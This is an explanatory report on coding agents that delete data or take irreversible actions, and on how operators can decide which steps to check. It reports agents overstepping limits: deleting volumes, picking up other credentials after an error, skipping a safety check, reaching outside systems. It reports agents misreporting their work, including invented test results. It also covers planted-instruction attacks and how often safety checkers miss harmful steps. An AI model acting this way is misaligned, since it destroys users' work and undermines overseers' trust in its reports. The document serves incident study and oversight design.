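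When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote a long admission that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, had not checked, and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane and many news reports presented this as the agent's confession.

The admission is poor evidence of the agent's reasons. The model wrote it after the deletion, in reply to a question that called for an explanation. It could probably have written something similar about another agent's deletion if Crane had presented that deletion as its own. Crane could check parts of the admission against the session record, such as the statement that nobody had asked for a deletion. But the record of commands can't show whether the agent really believed the volume was a staging volume. If it did, the case combines overeager initiative with an honest mistake, though the admission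 is the only evidence of the mistake.

Other agents have given plainly false accounts of what they did. Among cases where public reports record how the agent reacted to the harm, Zhong and colleagues found that the agent misreported events in 11 percent, for example by inventing test results or recovery steps. It apologised in 21 percent and carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in the remaining 68 percent.

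### A study of 290 reports

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026. They found 205 on GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults, and the rest on social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of software vulnerabilities. They left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Of the reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate a way to attack an agent, and 83 point out a flaw without showing that it had any effect. The researchers analysed 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its work.

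They traced the causes to the model, to the harness that runs its commands, and to the user who reviews them:

| Where the cause lay | Reports | Main forms |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | Wrong action (130); failure to follow instructions (56); planted instructions (21) |
| Harness | 218 | Failed safeguards (147); access rules that did not fit the task (130) |
| User review | 105 | Automatic approval of every step (80); unclear approval prompts (31) |

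The counts overlap because a report can have several causes. The harness has the highest count, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that infrastructure is the main problem, because almost any accident can count as a failure of the safeguards that should have stopped it. Zhong and colleagues also offer their own remedy, a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them, which may have drawn their attention to faults of that kind.

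The model's wrong actions include 50 cases in which it understood the task but did more than the user asked. One user asked an agent to delete only the files the agent had created, and it deleted all the project's code. In 76 cases the agent pursued a different goal from the user's, for example by deleting files that the user wanted to archive. Another 27 involved badly formed commands. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and instead deleted the user's home folder, because the command line treats that symbol as the folder's address.

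Users had often given instructions that should have prevented the harm. In 38 reports, the model ignored them. In 28, the instructions were no longer in the text given to the model, because the harness shortens the record of a long session. So a user who says at the start that a folder is off limits can't assume that the agent still has that warning hours later.

User review played a part in 105 reports. In 80 of them, the user had set the harness to approve everything, often because of approval fatigue, so nobody was reviewing the steps. In 31, the user saw a prompt that did not make the command's effect clear. A few cases fall into both groups. Most of these cases therefore show what happens without review and provide little evidence of how well people judge the prompts they do read.

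The study also can't be used to calculate how often agents cause damage, because most people who lose a file never write about it in public, and some don't find out. Coding agents have millions of users, and if they had two million, the 158 cases of confirmed harm would amount to fewer than one in every ten thousand users, but that figure leaves out the unreported cases. In 8 percent of the reports with the relevant information, the affected user was unaware of the harm, and the case became public only because a security researcher described it. The study also leaves out harmful steps that a user refused, since they did no damage.

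Comparisons between products have the same weakness. Claude Code accounts for 97 of the reports and GitHub's Copilot for 28, but the difference may only reflect how many people use each product for risky work and where they post their complaints.

### Deletions reported since

In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 working files in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* retold the story, but the post is its only source and has since disappeared. The developer had asked the agent to make eleven repairs to a collection of programs, working on copies and leaving the originals alone. Ten went smoothly, and for the last, the agent had to replace an old test copy with a new one.

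The old copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary folders in Windows but lead to folders elsewhere on the computer. Here they led to the live files. The agent had written a script meant to delete the old copy without following links, according to Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*. But the script recognised only a different kind of link, so it followed the junctions and deleted the live files too. It also destroyed the stored project history that could have restored them.

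If the report is accurate, this was an honest mistake in a step the job required. The developer would presumably have approved a plan with the line "delete the old test copy", and even a programmer reading the script might have overlooked the difference between the two kinds of link.

An October case is even more doubtful. The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of the television series *The Challenge Sverige* after the production company gave it access to a server. The broadcaster, TV4, at first confirmed only a "technical breakdown" (TechRadar, *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*). Its programme director then said the claim that an agent was responsible was untrue (Observator News, *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră*), and TV4's investigation blamed "the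 human factor" (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*). The raw footage survived, but the editors have to start again and the premiere has moved to 2027. Unless better evidence appears, the case should not count as damage by an agent.

During 2026, agents under test also accessed outside systems without authorisation. In July, for example, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent invented information about an unsolved murder to a US police website while carrying out test tasks, according to Observator News. Anthropic has warned that models may resort to unintended strategies when given an impossible task.

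### When an approved plan fails

If the agent at PocketOS had shown Crane a plan for the staging task before starting, he would probably have approved it. The plan could hardly have included deleting a volume, because the agent turned to that only after the credential problem. The agent in Anthropic's log that searched for other tokens did so after an authentication error. Another agent in the log was installing a new version of a program when a preliminary safety check failed, and it retried with an option that skips the check. In all three cases, the agent took the harmful step in response to an obstacle that a reader of the plan would not have known about.

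Approving a plan therefore does not mean approving whatever the agent does to complete it. If line 1 of the plan for the full server fails, an agent that removes the container images first is only changing the order of the approved steps. But it might also log in to another machine and store the logs there, which serves the same goal but which the administrator never agreed to.

Agents need to work around errors to finish long tasks, but the same ability can lead them to overstep what was asked. A test that checks only the final result counts a repair as a full success even if the agent used a borrowed password to make it. An operator who uses such a test to choose an agent may pick one that is more likely to overstep.

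Asking the user about every change of plan would remove much of that benefit. Agents often run into small errors, such as a mistyped file name or a missing program, and most repairs are harmless. A more practical rule is to ask only when the new step uses a password, machine or folder that the approved plan did not involve, or when it switches off a safeguard. This rule would have stopped the PocketOS agent when it picked up the token, provided that something other than the model enforced it. The model's existing instructions against destructive commands did not stop it from running one.

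Even this rule would miss some harmful repairs. When the compression fails, the agent could delete the old logs instead. That would use the same folder and permissions as the approved step and free more space. But the administrator may have no way to recover deleted logs, while she could have unpacked compressed ones whenever she needed them.

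## Finding the steps that cannot be undone

An operator who can't check every step needs to know which ones can't be undone, such as deleting the logs instead of compressing them. Researchers have described such steps using the idea of ergodicity, which has two meanings in this literature. More recently, they have tried to sort agents' tools into classes.

### Two meanings of ergodicity

Moldovan and Abbeel work with Markov decision processes. These are mathematical models in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and the world moves to a new state with some probability. A policy is a rule for choosing the action in each state. They call a process ergodic if, for any two states $s$ and $s'$, some policy is certain to take the agent from one to the other eventually:

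$$\forall s, s' \;\; \exists \pi : \;\; P_\pi(\text{reach } s' \mid \text{start in } s) = 1.$$

A robot helicopter learning to fly can't undo a crash, because it can't repair itself. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore restrict it to policies that give it at least a probability $\delta$, set by the user, of getting home whenever someone recalls it. Novice pilots do something similar when they hover low enough that the helicopter would land safely if they switched it off.

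On this definition, safety depends on the whole course of action. Deleting "backup_old" is safe if the plan copies the folder first and unsafe otherwise. The agent must also know the way back in advance. In an example from Moldovan and Abbeel, one of two routes out of a place certainly leads back, but the agent can't tell which, so they count going there as unsafe. Crane had a similar problem after the PocketOS deletion, when the data still existed at Railway but he did not know whether anyone could recover it.

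The physicist Ole Peters uses the word for a property of averages. According to Peters (2019), in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, a quantity $f$ is ergodic if its average over one long run equals its expected value, which is the average over all possible states weighted by their probabilities:

$$\lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T} \int_0^T f(\omega(t))\, dt = \int f(\omega)\, P(\omega)\, d\omega.$$

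His standard example is a coin toss that raises a player's wealth by 50 percent on heads and cuts it by 40 percent on tails. The expected factor per toss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1.5 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.6 = 1.05,$$

which looks like a good bet. Suppose four players start with \$100 each and toss twice, and each gets a different one of the four possible sequences. They end with \$225, \$90, \$90 and \$36. The average is \$110.25, a gain of 5 percent per toss, but three of the four have lost money.

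Over a long game, a player gets about as many heads as tails, and each pair of one head and one tail multiplies the player's wealth by $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$, a loss of about 5 percent per toss ($\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.949$). After 100 tosses, the expected wealth is about \$13,150, but a player with 50 heads and 50 tails has 52 cents, and only about 14 percent of players are ahead. As *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024) explains, a few players with enormous fortunes account for the rising average.

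A process can be ergodic in one of these senses and not in the other. In the coin game, a player can recover from any loss with a long enough streak of heads, but the two averages differ. If an agent eventually deletes the only copy of a folder in every possible run, the long-run average is the same in every run because the folder always ends up gone, but nobody can get it back.

Reachability is the relevant sense when deciding whether to check a particular step. Peters's sense matters when a vendor quotes an average. If an agent destroys the database of one customer in ten thousand, the average loss per customer is tiny, and the vendor can budget for it. But the customer who lost the database bears the whole loss, unless insurance or a similar arrangement spreads it.

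Peters also makes the broader claim that economics has wrongly assumed ergodicity since its beginnings. The economists Peter Wakker and Tong Wang rejected this in a reply with Jason Doctor, and the Tinbergen Institute's *Views of fellows Peter Wakker and Tong Wang on the ergodicity problem* (2020) describes their paper as showing that Peters's work rests on elementary errors. The arithmetic of the coin does not depend on who is right. Under standard theory, a player can also have reason to turn down the bet, for example if they value money by its logarithm, as Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738. Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, show that the two approaches recommend the same choices when how the player values money matches how their wealth grows. Their long-run result also becomes certain only as the number of rounds grows without limit, so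 it offers little guidance to someone who will run an agent once.

### Forgiving test worlds

Kambhampati and colleagues argued that papers reporting successful planning had tested models in worlds that were forgiving in the reachability sense. They distinguished knowing which actions a task involves from assembling those actions into a sequence that works. A model can write a list of things to do for a wedding that looks like a plan until someone tries to carry it out. Assembly becomes hard when one step interferes with another. When the group removed this interference from its own test domains, the models produced more plans that worked.

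Their example of a forgiving world was AlfWorld, a text-based simulator of a household in which an agent does jobs such as washing a mug and putting it on a shelf. Two well-known designs did well there: ReAct and Reflexion, in which the model criticises its own failed attempt and then tries again. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that steps in AlfWorld can interfere with each other, but say that the ReAct and Reflexion papers largely avoided the difficulty by working on one subgoal at a time or by relying on the forgiving nature of the simulator. An agent that looks for the mug in the wrong cupboard can open the next one. Reflexion needs an even more forgiving world, one in which the household is put back in order before each new attempt.

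This explanation does not fit the newer results from Corrêa and colleagues, whose models got one attempt at each task and no help with repairs. Some of the domains also included steps that could not be undone. In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner stays there. In the standard version of the spanner domain, the worker can only walk forwards and each spanner works once, so a worker who passes a spanner they need later can't go back for it. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved every task in the spanner domain, so it can evidently plan around one-way steps when it has a complete description of the world.

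On a real server, nobody gives the agent such a description. Much of the evidence about agents also still comes from settings where they can recover from mistakes. A coding agent may fail nineteen times before its program works, and its success rate does not include those failures. This part of the 2024 argument still holds for the newest models. An operator can learn more from a trial on a copy by counting the steps that the agent later had to reverse or repair. If it repaired ten mistakes in a hundred successful runs, those mistakes did almost no harm on the copy, but some of them might have been permanent on the live machine.

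### Five classes of reversibility

Reachability is a yes-or-no property, and it ignores cost. The administrator could perhaps reconstruct last year's accounts from paper receipts, so the deletion of "backup_old" might count as reversible even if the work took her three months. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use a finer scale. They are at Two Much Labs in Singapore, and they sort the actions of agents into five classes, each with a suggested rule for when the agent may act alone:

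| Class | What it takes to recover | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside the agent | Act without asking |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or spend from an agreed budget |
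| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or an open-ended effort; also covers changes to access rights, login details and availability | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone |

The operator can still authorise an R4 action explicitly. An action with several effects takes the class of its worst effect. A tool the system doesn't recognise goes into R4 unless its supplier has given trusted information about it.

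An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three conditions. Someone must have recorded the complete earlier state, in a version history or a copy made beforehand. Whoever is acting must already have the authority to restore that state without anyone else's help. And people outside must not have seen, received or acted on the change. A log of everything the agent did may meet the first condition, but it doesn't meet the other two.

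A copy alone is therefore not enough to make a deletion R1. If the administrator's agent deletes "backup_old" and the only copy is on a system that another department controls, the deletion is R3, because she has to ask that department to restore it. The PocketOS deletion would be R3 for the same reason, since only Railway could restore the data.

Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to language models. They put 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4, the class for irreversible actions. R4 therefore contains more than half of the tools that change anything.

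The protocol already lets suppliers label a tool as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi could translate these labels into their own classes for 481 tools, and the result differed from their own rating for 118 of them. The protocol has no label for an action that someone can make up for at a known cost, so the translation never produced R2. The translated labels would have let the agent act without approval for 20 tools where their ratings required it, and would have required approval for 41 tools where their ratings did not.

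These comparisons depend on the accuracy of the ratings, which Waghmare and Sufi made with the help of an AI system and call drafts. Sufi then reviewed 150 tools, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI system proposed. He rated 148 of them, and 75 of his ratings matched the registry, 67 were stricter and 6 were more lenient.

Sufi disagreed most about R1, the only class in which an agent may change something first and tell the user afterwards. Of the 31 tools the registry lists there, he kept one and moved 15 to R2, 10 to R3 and 5 to R4. Some of the disagreement was about whether to count people who might notice a change, and about who could carry out the recovery. Waghmare and Sufi warn against treating the review as a measure of accuracy, because Sufi was not independent and knew what the AI system had suggested. Even so, the review gives operators reason to distrust any label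 that calls a change fully restorable until someone has tried to restore it.

The scheme also works better for agents whose tools each do one thing, such as cancelling an order, because those tools are fairly easy to classify. The agent on the full server has a single tool that can run any command, so its worst possible action is irreversible. To avoid asking about every command, the operator would need rules that recognise harmless ones. Waghmare and Sufi's software supports such rules and passed all 738 of their checks, but they derived the expected answers from the rules themselves. They say the result does not show that the software can reliably classify arbitrary code or scripts.

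### Testing the classes on recorded runs

Sorting actions by reversibility might reduce the number of approval prompts, because the agent would not have to ask before making changes that are easy to undo. To test this, Waghmare and Sufi analyzed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from 2025. About half the runs came from AgentDojo, which tests whether planted instructions can mislead an agent, and the rest came from τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. Without rerunning the agent, they counted how many of its 12,076 recorded tool calls each rule would have stopped for approval.

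Planted instructions achieved the attacker's goal in 47 runs, and in 29 of these the researchers could identify the action responsible. The table shows how many of those 29 actions each rule would have stopped, and how many prompts it would have caused in the 1,209 runs without an attack.

| Rule for asking | Prompts in harmless runs | Attack actions stopped, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 |
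| Ask about every action that changes something | 1,895 | 18 |
| Ask according to the reversibility classes | 1,904 | 29 |
| The same, with copies saved before some file edits | 1,903 | 29 |

The classes would have caused nine more prompts than the simple rule of asking about every change. Either way, the agent would have stopped at about one call in five, and only about 15 percent of the harmless runs that succeeded would have finished without a prompt.

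The breakdown by type of work suggests why. In the three customer-service domains (airlines, shops and telecoms), the classes and the simple rule would have caused the same number of prompts. Agents there change bookings, orders and accounts, and hardly any of those changes meet all three conditions for R1. Saving copies made little difference because only 15 recorded file edits qualified, and 14 of those were in runs with an attack. The replay did not include coding agents, which spend much of their time editing files that the user has under version control, so the result might be different for them.

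The classes caught more attacks than the simple rule, but the reason has little to do with whether an action can be undone. All 11 additional actions they stopped involved reading from the web. To fetch a page, an agent has to send an address, and an agent following planted instructions can put private data in that address. If the agent has read any data during the session, the software therefore treats a later web request as R4 unless the operator has approved the destination. When Waghmare and Sufi counted web requests as ordinary reading instead, the classes stopped 18 of the 29 actions, the same as the simple rule.

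A replay also can't show what would have happened after a prompt. The user might have approved the attack, or the agent might have tried something else after a refusal. Waghmare and Sufi say they have no evidence that their system reduces harm in practice.

### Scoring a plan by its way back

The five classes depend on someone rating each tool in advance. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe a program that looks for the way back when the agent is about to act. A person first writes down how the effects of each tool can be reversed. Before the agent makes a change, the program searches this description for a sequence of actions that would undo it, and gives each undoing action $u$ a score $\phi(u)$ between 0 and 1:

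- If an action exactly reverses the change, the score is $w$, the author's confidence in that entry.
- If the reversal works only under some condition, such as a time limit, the score is $w$ when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.
- If an action only makes up for the change, the score is $w(1 - \ell)$, where $\ell$ is a weight for what is lost, such as a cancellation fee.
- If the change uses something up for good or has an effect outside the system, the score is 0.

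The sequence $\pi$ as a whole gets the score of its weakest step:

$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u).$$

The program refuses any change that scores below 0.80 or that it cannot find a way to undo. With $w = 0.95$, a cancellation with a loss weight of 0.1 scores 0.855 and passes, while one with a loss weight of 0.2 scores 0.76 and fails. A plan's score is that of its lowest-scoring step, so a plan that would need ten cancellations at the same fee scores the same as a plan that would need one. However, this rule also prevents many harmless steps from offsetting a single irreversible one, as they could if the program took an average.

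Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench with six mostly small models in three domains. The average task score, on a scale from 0 to 1, improved in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. On the airline tasks, four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18, but the score of the strongest, Qwen3.5-27B, fell from 0.66 to 0.54. On the retail tasks, the score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.46 to 0.21. In that domain, POLAR mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which are often what the customer has asked for.

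Even the gains may have little to do with reversibility. In one comparison, Kang and colleagues disabled most of the program's known ways to undo changes, so it refused nearly every change to a booking. A small model's score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 when the program worked normally. Weak agents may have made many wrong changes to bookings, in which case any rule that blocked changes would have helped. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown an advantage over plain refusal. They also point out that task scores do not measure prevented harm, and that the program never tests whether a change can be undone in practice.

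Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, give a number to a whole task instead of a plan. They were interested in users who change their minds while an agent is working, and they divide actions into reading, reversible, compensable and irreversible ones. The reversibility ratio of a task $T$ is the share of its tools that only read or whose effects the agent can exactly undo:

$$\rho(T) = \frac{\text{number of reading and reversible tools}}{\text{number of all tools available for } T}.$$

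An operator can calculate this ratio before the agent starts, but it is a poor guide to what the agent will do. An agent with nine reading tools and one that sends payments has a ratio of 0.9, whether it makes one payment or a hundred. The agent on the full server has a single tool that runs every command, and its ratio is 0. Zhai and colleagues infer that a run of $n$ steps will contain, on average, at least $(1 - \rho)n$ steps that are costly or impossible to undo. That follows only if the agent uses the tools that take such steps at least in proportion to their number.

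Their more useful point is that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". Even a better model can't recall a payment that has gone through. In their 1,008 runs with simulated tools, users changed their instructions partway through. One method went back only as far as the first conflicting step that the agent could not exactly undo, while another undid what it could and started again. The results scored similarly for quality (3.07 and 3.17 out of 5), but the first method discarded 0.8 completed steps per run and the second discarded 11.4.

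A good planner can still help by leaving irreversible steps until last or avoiding them. On the server, compressing the logs and removing the unused images may free enough space. If the agent measured the free space before deleting "backup_old" instead of afterwards, it might never need to delete the folder.

### Why an undo can fail

Even when an action has an obvious opposite, undoing it can erase work that someone has done in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let a second writer change it, and then restored the copy they had saved before the agent's edit. This removed the agent's mistake but also erased the second writer's work every time. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, worked better. It removed the agent's edit and kept the second writer's when the two were in different paragraphs. When both had changed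 the same line, the merge stopped and left the decision to a person.

Databases and version control have the same problem. In one test, an agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the researchers then undid the agent's step by deleting the table. This also deleted the other person's row, but a check that compared the database with its original state would have reported a perfect recovery. In another test, the researchers tried to undo an agent's commit (a saved set of changes to a project) after a colleague had added one, and the command undid the colleague's commit instead. A simple safeguard prevented both errors by blocking the undo if the state had changed since the agent's step.

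Undoing an action sometimes restores only part of the earlier state. The usual command for taking back a commit worked in the ordinary case, but when the agent had committed in the middle of merging two versions of a project, the command lost the record that a merge was under way. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three restored unsaved text from a more elaborate editor. These were small tests on artificial examples, chosen to probe particular claims, so they don't measure how often recovery fails in general. But even a few exceptions show that a tool's name is a poor guide to whether someone can undo its effects.

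Disclosure is harder to reverse than a change to a file. If an agent emails a customer list to the wrong address, the sender can delete the message from the outbox, but the recipient still knows what it said. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put any intended delivery to outsiders in R4. Zhai and colleagues instead use a sent email as an example of a compensable action, because the agent can send a correction. Who is right depends on the message. A correction can fix a wrong meeting time but not a leaked medical record. A leaked password falls in between, because replacing it works only if nobody has used it first. A rule based only on the tool treats all three messages alike, so it will either ask for approval too often or miss the serious case.

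Other actions are reversible only for a while. Shops accept returns for some weeks, and many services keep deleted files for a limited period. Waghmare and Sufi's registry has a field for such recovery windows, but they did not test what happens when one expires and the user can no longer undo the action. Railway's website, for example, allows 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume. A volume deleted there on Friday evening can be recovered on Saturday but may be lost for good by the time staff return on Monday. An agent that may act first and notify later therefore needs someone who will read the notice before the window closes.

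## Calculating when a check is worth its cost

If the administrator's agent compresses a thousand log files one by one and she spends 20 seconds reading each command, the check takes her about five and a half hours, even if every command is harmless. Whether the check is worth that time depends on how often the commands would do harm, how much harm they would do, and how many of the harmful ones she would notice.

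### The basic rule

Suppose a step is harmful with probability $p$ and causes a loss $L$ if it runs. Without a check, the expected loss from the step is $pL$. A checker costs $c$ per step and catches a share $d$ of the harmful steps, so its miss rate is $1-d$. It also blocks a share $f$ of the harmless steps, and each of these false alarms costs $k$. With the check, the expected cost of the step is

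$$c + p(1-d)L + (1-p)fk.$$

The check pays when this is less than $pL$, which simplifies to

$$p\,d\,L > c + (1-p)fk.$$

The left side is the loss that the check prevents on average, and the right side is what the check costs.

Here is an illustrative example. The administrator's time is worth \$100 an hour and she reads each command for 20 seconds, so $c$ is about 56 cents. One step in a thousand is harmful, and false alarms cost nothing. She catches 13.6 percent of harmful steps, as paid testers did in a study by Anthropic. The check then breaks even at

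$$L = \frac{0.556}{0.001 \times 0.136} \approx 4{,}100 \text{ dollars}.$$

If the step might overwrite a scratch file that takes \$5 worth of work to recreate, the 56-cent check prevents less than a tenth of a cent of loss on average. If the step might destroy a production database, at a cost of \$100,000, the check prevents \$13.60 of loss on average, about 24 times what it costs.

Whether a check is worth its cost also depends on $p$, and an operator can often tell which steps are riskier than average. If one in fifty of the agent's deletion commands is harmful, checking those commands breaks even when each harmful one would cause a loss of about \$200.

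Comparing break-even losses is not enough to choose between two checks. Suppose the administrator could spend two minutes on each command and catch 80 percent of the harmful ones. This check costs \$3.33, and its break-even loss of about \$4,200 is almost the same as the quick check's. But for the production database it prevents an average of \$80 of loss per step, so it leaves her about \$77 better off, compared with \$13 for the quick check.

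For a series of identical steps, the rule recommends checking either all of them or none. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a reason to check only some: an unnoticed error can spoil later steps that build on it, so each unchecked step is more dangerous when many others are also unchecked. If a share $a$ of steps runs without review, the cost per step in its model is

$$T(a) = c(1-a) + ha(1+\beta a),$$

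where $h$ is the expected harm from one unreviewed step and $\beta$ measures how strongly errors spread. In its example, the best policy leaves 78 percent of steps unreviewed when $h$ is a third of the review cost, 8 percent when $h$ is 0.8 of it, and none when $h$ is higher than the review cost. The book offers this as a conceptual model and did not estimate it from data. It also assumes that review catches every error, so it would recommend too much review by someone who misses most of them.

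### False alarms, waiting and lost work

False alarms matter most when the check itself takes few resources. The model that checks steps in Claude Code's auto mode blocks 0.4 percent of harmless steps and catches 83 percent of harmful ones. If one step in a thousand is harmful, the model produces about five false alarms for every harmful step it catches.

A false alarm rate of 0.4 percent is usually tolerable because, according to Anthropic, each false alarm leads to a single retry. The agent receives the refusal with a reason and tries another approach. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, however, the software stops the agent and calls a person, or ends the run if it can't reach one. The last false alarm then delays or prevents the rest of the agent's work. At a rate of 0.4 percent, an agent doing nothing wrong would reach twenty refusals in about 5,000 steps.

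When a person does the checking, the wait for their answer can cost far more than the time they spend reading the request. Suppose the agent asks for approval at six in the evening and the administrator sees the request at nine the next morning. If an hour of the agent's work is worth \$2, the 15-hour delay costs \$30, and the break-even loss in the example rises from \$4,100 to about \$225,000. If nobody needs the result before noon, the delay may cost nothing.

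Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. This shows how often the old prompts stopped the agent, but the value of the extra working time depends on what it produced. The 25 percent rise in pull requests among business customers is uncertain, but it comes closer to measuring lost output. An operator who includes lost output in $c$ should not also add reading time, because it is one reason output is lower.

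Too few checks can also waste time. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise agents that booked travel, edited images and did similar jobs. When the final result looked wrong, people typically reviewed the steps from the beginning, told the agent what to correct, and waited while it redid the rest. If the agent makes a mistake in step 3 of 30 and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo 28 steps.

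In a later experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents. They finished 13.54 percent sooner with checks at intermediate points than with one check at the end, and 81 percent of them preferred the intermediate checks. The experiment did not include a check after every step, but one of the first eight participants said they would rather do the job themselves than supervise that closely. All the errors in the experiment could be corrected, so the only loss was time.

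### When one loss ends everything

The basic rule lets small savings on many steps make up for a large loss on one. That is reasonable for a company that can absorb the loss. A company that would close if it lost its customer database never gets the later savings, so it needs to know its chance of getting through the whole run. If each step is ruinous with probability $p$, and the checker catches a share $d$ of ruinous steps, the chance of surviving $n$ steps is

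$$P = \bigl(1 - p(1-d)\bigr)^n.$$

With $p = 0.001$, this gives:

| Share of ruinous steps caught | Chance of surviving 1,000 steps | Longest run with a 99% chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| None (unchecked) | 37% | 10 steps |
| 13.6% | 42% | 11 steps |
| 83% | 84% | 59 steps |

Over a thousand steps, the quick human check raises the production database's chance of survival by only five percentage points, even though the check seemed well worth doing. Raising that chance to 99 percent would require a checker that catches about 99 percent of ruinous steps.

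A checker's catch rate also varies with the task. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test, found that Claude Code's checker missed significantly more than 17 percent of harmful steps on deliberately ambiguous tasks, partly because it does not look at some file edits. If the checker caught only half of the ruinous steps, the chance of surviving 1,000 steps would be 61 percent.

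Averages over many users can hide this risk. If 10,000 customers each run 1,000 unchecked steps, and each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruining the customer, about 6,300 of them are ruined. The vendor can still truthfully report that only about one step in a thousand did any harm, but that average is as misleading as the one in Peters's coin game.

The average also hides differences between customers. Suppose a tenth of them face a 1 percent risk on every step and the rest face none. The average risk still starts at one in a thousand, but about 1,000 customers, nearly all of those at risk, are ruined instead of 6,300. Once they are gone, the agent looks perfectly safe in the vendor's figures, although nobody has improved it. Zhao's objection to METR's curve rests on the same effect.

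The survival formula assumes that errors at different steps are independent, but an agent that misunderstands one folder may misunderstand every folder like it. A checker's errors can be correlated too. A catch rate of 83 percent might mean that the checker has an 83 percent chance of catching any harmful step, or that it always catches most kinds of harmful step and never catches the others. If an agent's harmful steps are all of a kind the checker never catches, the agent has a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 steps, the same as with no checker. Running the same checker twice would not help in that case, whereas two independent checks would together miss only about 3 percent of harmful steps.

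A constant risk per step may still be a fair approximation for many tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested how success falls with the length of a task in 10,664 runs. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the best fit was a geometric curve, which is what a constant risk produces. In the other eight, success dropped sharply at a threshold, and strong models were almost perfect until the task reached that length. An operator who had seen only shorter runs would have no warning of the drop. The paper measured ordinary failures, and ruinous ones may follow a different curve.

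### Asking a mentor for help

Instead of submitting every step for approval, an agent could ask for help only in unfamiliar situations and learn from the answers. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied when this can be safe. At each of $T$ time steps, their agent observes its situation $x_t$ and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximise the product

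$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t),$$

which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. Its regret is the mentor's product minus its own. Since each factor is conditional on having survived so far, the product is correct even when errors are correlated. The survival formula above is the special case in which every factor is the same.

Plaut and colleagues require an agent's total regret, meaning its shortfall summed over all steps, to shrink to zero as the run gets longer. Most theories of learning require only that the average shortfall per step shrink to zero, which is too weak here. If the risk of a fatal error is $1/\sqrt{T}$ at each of $T$ steps, it shrinks as the run gets longer, but over 10,000 steps it is 1 percent each time, and the agent has practically no chance of surviving.

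The agent never observes its payoffs, because someone who survives a step does not find out how risky it was. It can learn only from the mentor, and only if advice carries over to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalization. If $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action in situation $x$, they assume that for some constant $\lambda$,

$$|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le \lambda \lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

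Using the mentor's answer from a slightly different situation can therefore add only a slight risk.

The first result is that if the agent asks the mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps as $T$ grows, its worst-case regret approaches 1. In that case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor would certainly have avoided one. To guarantee against this, the agent has to keep asking on a share of steps that doesn't shrink toward zero.

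The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, and the right action in each is unrelated to the right action in neighboring sections. For example, with a million steps, 1,000 questions, about 31,600 sections and $\lambda = 1$, the agent asks no questions in at least 97 percent of the sections. In those sections it has to guess between two actions, and it is wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess has, on average, only about a 1 in 126,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but the agent makes about 484,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 2 percent.

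The second result is positive. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose total regret and the rate at which it asks the mentor for help both shrink to zero as the run gets longer. The result requires local generalization, and the agent must know a class of policies that contains the mentor's. That class must be simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are never catastrophic. Formally, it must have finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension if the environment does not concentrate too heavily on a few situations. Both dimensions measure how many different patterns of answers the policies in the class can produce.

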